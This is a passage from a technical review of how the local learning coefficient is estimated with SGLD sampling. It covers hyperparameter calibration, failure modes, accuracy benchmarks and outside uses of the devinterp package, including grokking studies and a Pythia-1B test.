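Lau and colleagues list smaller steps, shorter chains and a larger $\gamma$ as possible remedies, but warn that the first two can leave the area underexplored and that a large $\gamma$ can outweigh the loss. In this example, the estimate rises to about −0.4 when $\gamma$ is 600 and moves closer to zero as $\gamma$ increases further, but it never becomes positive. Raising $\gamma$ makes the estimate look better without improving the starting point. For severe cases, Lau and colleagues suggest keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 and gradually reducing the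 step size while lengthening the chain.

If the loss is still rising at the end, the chain hasn't finished spreading out and the estimate is too low. The chain needs more steps or, if the sweep allows it, larger ones.

**The chain drops into a different solution.** This can happen in the toy model of superposition, a small network that represents more features than it has dimensions. Lau and colleagues recount earlier work which found that the model's loss falls in steps during training while its LLC rises in steps. A chain that starts on one of the higher-loss steps can fall to a lower one, in which case the loss trace drops suddenly and levels off again.

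The estimate can look reasonable even when the chain has moved to a different solution with a lower loss. Suppose the trained solution has a loss of 0.5 and an LLC of 20, and a nearby one has a loss of 0.1 and an LLC of 25. With $n\beta = 30$, a chain that moves to the second solution averages a loss of $0.1 + 25/30 \approx 0.93$. Subtracting the starting loss of 0.5 and multiplying by 30 gives an estimate of 13, which is not the LLC of either solution. If the chain moves during burn-in, the recorded draws look stable, so users should plot the whole trace, including burn-in.

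### A calibration in full

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe a complete calibration in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers (two layers, 2.65 million weights) on sequences of up to 16 input–output pairs. A hidden linear rule plus some noise generated each sequence, and the network had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs. The number of different rules in training ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further network was trained on an unlimited number of rules.

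When trained on an intermediate number of rules, the networks first learned ridge regression, a general method, and later specialised in the rules they had seen. Carroll and colleagues suspected that the general solution came first because it was simpler, and that the specialised one replaced it because it was more accurate. To test this, they needed LLC estimates they could compare across networks.

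They began by sweeping $\epsilon$ and $n\beta$ on a few training runs and checkpoints, using 1,000 draws after 500 burn-in steps. Some combinations diverged. Among the rest, they looked for a plateau where the estimate did not depend on $\epsilon$. Within it, they chose the largest $n\beta$ they could, to get close to the theoretical value, and then the largest $\epsilon$, to keep the chains short. Their final settings were:

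| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Inverse temperature, nβ | 30 |
| Step size, ε | 0.00005 |
| Localization strength, γ | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 1,024 |
| Chains | 8 |
| Steps per chain | 4,000 |
| Steps discarded as burn-in | 2,500 |

Estimating the LLC took roughly one hour per training run on a TPU, Google's AI chip. Each network trained on 153.6 million sequences, so the theoretical value of $n\beta$, $n/\log n$, is about 8 million, roughly 270,000 times the chosen value.

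Carroll and colleagues then checked the longer chains with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be below about 1.1 or 1.2. They also used the Geweke diagnostic, which is the difference between the average of the first 10% of the recorded draws and that of the last 50%, divided by the expected noise in that difference. It should lie between −2 and 2, but most chains were well outside this range.

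They disregarded the extreme Geweke values because the test flags even tiny trends when draws cluster tightly. Instead, they measured the difference it tests as a percentage of the overall average. This was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22. Their approach is reasonable if a 1% error doesn't matter, but it has to be a percentage of the LLC or of the excess loss. If the starting loss is 1.0 and the chain averages 1.1, a 1% drift in the raw loss changes the LLC estimate by 11%.

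The remaining checkpoints were mostly from the end of training, in networks trained on few rules. Their traces had not fully settled, but Carroll and colleagues kept the same settings so that comparisons would be fair.

### Keeping the settings fixed

Lau and colleagues took the same approach with image classifiers. They calibrated once for each set of experiments and used those settings at every checkpoint. They removed by hand the few chains that diverged or gave negative estimates, and report that these were too rare to change the curves. If negative estimates were common, removing only those would raise the average.

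Using the same settings at every checkpoint rules out a change in settings as the cause of a change in the estimate, but the error can still vary between checkpoints. Suppose the loss near the trained weight sharpens during training from $w^2$ to $10w^2$. The true LLC stays at 0.5, but at $n\beta = 30$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0$ the estimate rises from 0.508 to 0.588, which looks like growing complexity. Repeating a few checkpoints at half the step size would reveal the error, because the 0.588 estimate would fall to about 0.54 while the 0.508 estimate would hardly move.

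Models of different sizes are harder to compare, because larger ones tend to need smaller steps. Lau and colleagues reduced the step size 25-fold and made the chains five times as long when they moved from deep linear networks with about a thousand parameters to ones with 100 million.

### Settings that help define the answer

Step size, burn-in and chain length affect how well the sampler approximates the local posterior. The approximation error should disappear with small enough steps and long enough chains. The inverse temperature and localization strength are part of the local posterior's definition, so changing them changes the distribution that even a perfect sampler would draw from. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, acknowledge that they "currently lack a rigorous understanding" of how to choose either one.

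Researchers who measure influence can tune the settings against an outside test, in which they retrain the network without some of its data and check the predictions. Kreer and colleagues found that their accuracy on this kind of test was stable across a wide range of settings, although they say the best values are still poorly understood, especially for language models. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* used the settings whose predictions correlated best with retraining, including $\gamma = 5{,}000$, which is 500,000 times the value Carroll and colleagues used for a different network and purpose. Choosing settings this way makes the reported correlation look better than it would on a fresh test. No equivalent experiment gives the correct LLC for an ordinary network.

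The inverse temperature can change the LLC estimate even with exact sampling and no localization. For the loss $w^4 + 0.01w^2$, the estimate at $n\beta = 30$ is about 0.26, close to the 1/4 of a pure $w^4$ loss, because the sampler moves far enough from zero for the $w^4$ term to dominate. At $n\beta = 1{,}000{,}000$, the sampler stays close to zero, where the $w^2$ term dominates, and the estimate is about 0.49. The true LLC is 0.5 because it is defined in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, but the estimate of 0.26 correctly describes the loss at a coarser scale.

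Kreer and colleagues suggest using both $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ to study the loss landscape at different scales. Researchers therefore need to report both values with any LLC estimate, and those who claim that one network is simpler than another should check whether the networks' estimates keep the same order at other settings.

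## How accurate the estimates are and what others have done with them

Researchers sometimes need an LLC estimate to be numerically accurate, but more often they only need the order to be right, so they can tell which of two networks is simpler or whether complexity rose between two checkpoints. Developmental interpretability also requires the estimate to change when the structure inside a network changes. An estimator can do one of these well and another badly. For example, one that always returned half the true value would still rank networks perfectly.

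### Networks with a known LLC

Deep linear networks are the main large-scale test of the estimates' accuracy. These networks multiply the input by several matrices in a row. Many combinations of matrices give the same product, so the loss has the flat directions that make estimation hard. Miki Aoyagi published a formula in 2024 for the lowest LLC among such a network's optimal weights. Lau and colleagues compared their SGLD estimates with theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million parameters and reported good accuracy.

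Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that Lau's team generated the weights for that test at random. A random optimum can have an LLC above the minimum, so the formula gave only a lower bound on the true LLC. For their own benchmark, Hitchcock and Hoogland construct weights whose exact LLC is known. Some are at the most degenerate optima, where Aoyagi's formula holds exactly, in networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Others are at more typical optima, where calculating the LLC requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems. This limited those networks to about 10,000 parameters.

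They ran five samplers, with one chain per estimate, across a range of step sizes. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but with plain SGLD many chains diverged at those step sizes. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning and a similar sampler based on Adam, another training method, stayed accurate over a wider range and varied less between networks. They also put pairs of networks in the right order more reliably.

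Hitchcock and Hoogland favour RMSProp partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, the estimates jump to many times the theoretical maximum and the loss trace spikes. The Adam-like sampler gets worse gradually, and its loss traces still look normal. On attention heads in a four-layer language model, where nobody knows the true LLC, RMSProp failed by returning "not a number", while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values.

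The errors also depend on the kind of optimum. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate optima but was accurate at typical ones. RMSProp and the Adam-like sampler overestimated it at typical ones. Since the most degenerate optima have the lowest LLC, both errors tend to exaggerate the gap between simple and complex solutions. The estimates can therefore show correctly whether the LLC rose or fell but misstate by how much.

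The existing convergence theorems don't cover these networks, because with $N \geq 2$ layers the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$ and its gradient grows faster than the theorems allow. A 2011 result shows that such growth makes the basic, uncorrected sampler diverge.

On the loss $w^4$, a sampler can violate the theorems' conditions and still work. With $n\beta = 30$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and no localization, the gradient part of each step multiplies the weight by $1 - 0.06w^2$. Once the weight is more than about 5.8 from zero, each step overshoots by more than the last and the chain diverges. But the chain normally stays within about 0.25 of zero, so it would practically never get that far. The rare divergence matters for a theorem about the sampler's global behaviour, but not for a local estimate made from a few thousand steps.

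### Checks by outsiders

For ordinary nonlinear networks, danmackinlay's independent project *lambda_hat* gets a reference value from a slower sampler instead of a formula. The sampler is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a classic method that computes gradients on the whole dataset and rejects some steps to correct its errors. This method is feasible for networks with up to about 100,000 parameters. The code builds on BlackJAX, a general sampling library, and lets users vary the network size, dataset and sampler from the command line.

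This comparison can reveal errors from large steps, small batches or short chains, but not a poor choice of localization strength or inverse temperature, because both samplers would draw from the same badly chosen local posterior. The project's documentation doesn't report any results yet.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the estimator on linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a middle layer of $r$ units. The theoretical LLC is $100r - 0.5r^2$, and a curve fitted to the estimates had the terms $87.3r - 0.43r^2$. These terms give about 3,290 at $r = 50$, where the true value is 3,750, and about 4,430 at $r = 100$, where it is 5,000. The estimates are therefore 11–12% too low, but they still rank the two networks correctly by LLC.

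The same study found LLC estimates for polynomials below the theoretical value, which is half the parameter count because polynomials are regular models. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to an interval, such as −0.5 to 0.5, lets different coefficients produce the same function. This can't be the full explanation, because polynomials with different coefficients never agree on a whole interval.

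The sampler's settings are a more likely cause. On that interval $x^{10}$ is always below 0.001, so the coefficient of $x^{10}$ hardly affects the loss, and the localization strength of 1 dominates. With 500 examples and the $1/\log n$ rule, that coefficient taken alone would contribute about 0.000004 to the estimate instead of 0.5. Narrower intervals make this underestimate worse, which matches the results. The study used Lau's SGLD method with 2,000 steps for these tests and doesn't name its software.

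### Ranking networks

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all produced networks with lower estimated LLCs and better test accuracy. Most of the training losses fell to almost zero, so the LLC estimates distinguished networks with nearly the same training loss. This is indirect evidence that the estimates are accurate, since nobody knows the true order of the networks' LLCs.

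Modular addition allows a sharper test because theory predicts how the LLC should grow with the size of the problem. The network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a prime $p$. At a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, participants wrote their own SGLD sampler and applied it to networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons. The estimates grew linearly with $p$ for networks that had learned the general rule, as predicted, and roughly as $p^2$ for networks that had to memorise a random table, in line with the number of entries to remember.

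The estimates for the general rule were about double the theoretical value for a single circuit (a part of the network that carries out the computation), but they barely depended on how many circuits a network had learned. At the largest prime, networks with four to seven circuits had estimates within about 10% of each other. The project therefore supports comparisons between networks more strongly than the absolute numbers.

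### Grokking

The hackathon participants also estimated the LLC as the networks went from memorising to generalising during training. The estimates closely followed the loss on unseen data, even though the sampler used only training data. They got the clearest results by blocking the sampler from moving along the initial gradient, which stops it from continuing to train the network.

The package's grokking notebook shows the same pattern. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) derives exact LLC formulas for quadratic networks, a simple nonlinear family, and also finds that the LLC tracks generalisation as it emerges. This is useful because grokking is hard to predict from the training loss. But in modular addition, the solution that generalises is also the simpler one. On a task where generalising requires a more complex solution, the LLC could rise as the test loss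 falls.

Lakkapragada borrowed a law from chemistry to predict when a network will grok, proposing that the waiting time before grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their waiting times followed the predicted trend, but the fit was weak. The LLC estimates used a step size of 0.003, a localization strength of 5 and 500 steps.

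A second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, gave a trend in the opposite direction, but the direction changed with the method used to detect transitions. Lakkapragada called this test inconclusive. Even perfect LLC estimates might not have helped, because reaction rates in chemistry depend on the height of the barrier between two states, and the LLCs before and after a transition don't measure that height. The study lists estimating the barrier height as future work.

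### Changes in internal structure

Researchers at Timaeus and their collaborators used turning points in the LLC curve to divide the training of a small language model into stages. The model first learned which word tends to follow which, then learned common short phrases, and later formed induction heads. Most of the stages coincided with a visible change in the network's structure or behaviour.

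In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured individual components of a two-layer transformer to follow how its attention heads took on different roles. *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions* applies LLC estimation to the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a network's activations, and reports that the estimates distinguish these features from random directions.

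The direction of a change is hard to interpret. The LLC rose in some stages of the language model's training and fell in others. In *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, it fell as the heads specialised. Researchers can use a turning point to decide where to look, but they need other methods to find out what formed there.

In a 2026 alignment forum post, a critic argues that even this is too generous. The critic trained toy models of superposition and looked for a known event, a late jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2. Among 20 runs that differed only in random seed, only about a quarter showed a clean plateau followed by a jump. When a clean jump occurred, the LLC was consistently higher there than at random points in the same run. But the LLC signal did not reflect the features themselves, which had emerged much earlier, around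 step 700.

The author then made the inputs less sparse, so that the network kept exactly two features and had no such transition. The LLC drifted about three times as much over training as in the original setting. The author concluded that LLC drift mostly reflects general training, and that the LLC is useful only for confirming the results of other measurements.

These results are evidence against treating any change in the LLC as a sign of a new circuit. They matter because *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* had named toy models of superposition among the easiest places to confirm predicted transitions. The variation between seeds is a separate issue that concerns how the networks trained, since an accurate estimator should give different curves for networks that develop differently. The sparsity comparison is also harder to interpret than it looks, because changing the sparsity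 changes the data and therefore the loss, and a network that ends up with two features has still learned something. The post doesn't give its sampler settings, so readers can't tell how much of the drift came from sampling error.

### Losses on individual examples

The outside user who wrote a devinterp callback to record the loss on each input instead wanted to know which examples depend on fragile parts of the network. They tested this on a small classifier of handwritten digits, trained with 10% of its labels deliberately wrong. The network could learn the wrong labels only by memorising them. As expected, the loss on those examples rose more during sampling than the loss on correctly labelled ones.

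The same project grouped inputs whose losses rose and fell together in a transformer trained on both modular addition and modular multiplication, and used loss traces to detect memorised text in a large language model. Different temperatures revealed different groupings. In a discussion of the work, the author said the grouping might work so well partly because SGLD samples imperfectly and so mixes information from a range of temperatures. If so, useful groupings wouldn't show that the sampler was accurate.

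### A test with a billion parameters

Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared LLC estimates with a mechanism they had identified without using the LLC. They studied how Pythia-1B completes nested brackets, and used interventions such as switching off components to find the 26 components that carry out the task. They then ran plain SGLD on each of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks, each of its 16 layers, and the whole model. Repeating this for 154 checkpoints and two versions of the task produced 161 × 154 × 2 = 49,588 estimates.

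All of these estimates were finite, which only means that no calculation failed. Each used two chains with 100 to 150 burn-in steps and 60 draws, an inverse temperature of 1.77 and very weak localization. In about 90% of the component traces they checked, the loss was still rising during the recorded draws. The reported values also included the burn-in steps in the average. Leaving those steps out nearly doubled the typical estimate but hardly changed the ranking of components (correlation 0.994).

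To see how far the sampler had moved, Ji and colleagues ran devinterp 2.0's optimizer on five components and the full model at four checkpoints. They tried the settings from their sweep, the package's standard localization strength of 100, and a much higher strength.

| Settings | Typical movement, relative to weight size | Full-model loss at the final checkpoint (1.38 before sampling) |
|---|---|---|
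| Original sweep | 4.8 times | 10.56 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 0.00001 | 3.0 times | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 0.0001 | 6.9 times | 3.42 |
| γ = 1,000,000, ε = 0.0000001 | 0.08 times | 1.41 |

A model that guessed uniformly among Pythia's 50,304 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. For the full model, the original sweep therefore measured the effect of noise that almost completely destroys the network.

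With the standard localization, the estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, because the sampler was in effect training the model to complete brackets. This happened partly because Pythia learned from general text, so its weights are not at a minimum of the bracket loss. The strongest pull toward the original weights kept the model intact, but it also outweighed the loss, so the samples gave almost no information about the network. These chains didn't use the RMSProp preconditioning that did best on deep linear networks, so it is unclear whether it would help here.

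Ji and colleagues then measured the loss only at nearby weights that preserved the model's predictions, where it was very close to a parabola. At the final checkpoint, the resulting LLC estimates ranked the components almost exactly as a standard measure of curvature did, with a correlation of 0.997. The part of the estimate due to curvature grew without levelling off as the inverse temperature rose, so there was no natural value to report as the LLC. In theory the LLC improves on curvature by accounting for higher-order terms, but those terms made almost no difference at the scale where this model still worked.

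The estimates only partly matched the mechanism. On artificial bracket strings, ranking components by their local estimates gave an order similar to ranking them by the effect of switching them off, with a correlation of 0.64, but on brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16. The estimates from the original sweep followed the model's growing ability to track the last unmatched opening bracket, with a typical correlation of 0.60 after removing the overall time trend. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.05. This fits the forum critique, since the estimates followed the broad course of training but gave little indication of when a particular change happened. The evidence comes from one model and one simple task.

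### Who uses the package

Of these outside projects, only the study of individual examples and the displacement test on Pythia-1B clearly ran devinterp. The hackathon participants wrote their own sampler, and danmackinlay built on a different library. Ji and colleagues also cite studies of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, but Daniel Murfet of Timaeus co-wrote both. Published work therefore shows more outside interest in the LLC than use of the package.

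Download and star counts don't show how widely people use devinterp. Automated tests and mirror sites download packages repeatedly, and one researcher may install the same package on several machines. People may star a project on GitHub to bookmark or endorse it without ever running it. Neither count includes people who copied the method into their own code or separates users who got a stable estimate from those who gave up when their first chains diverged.
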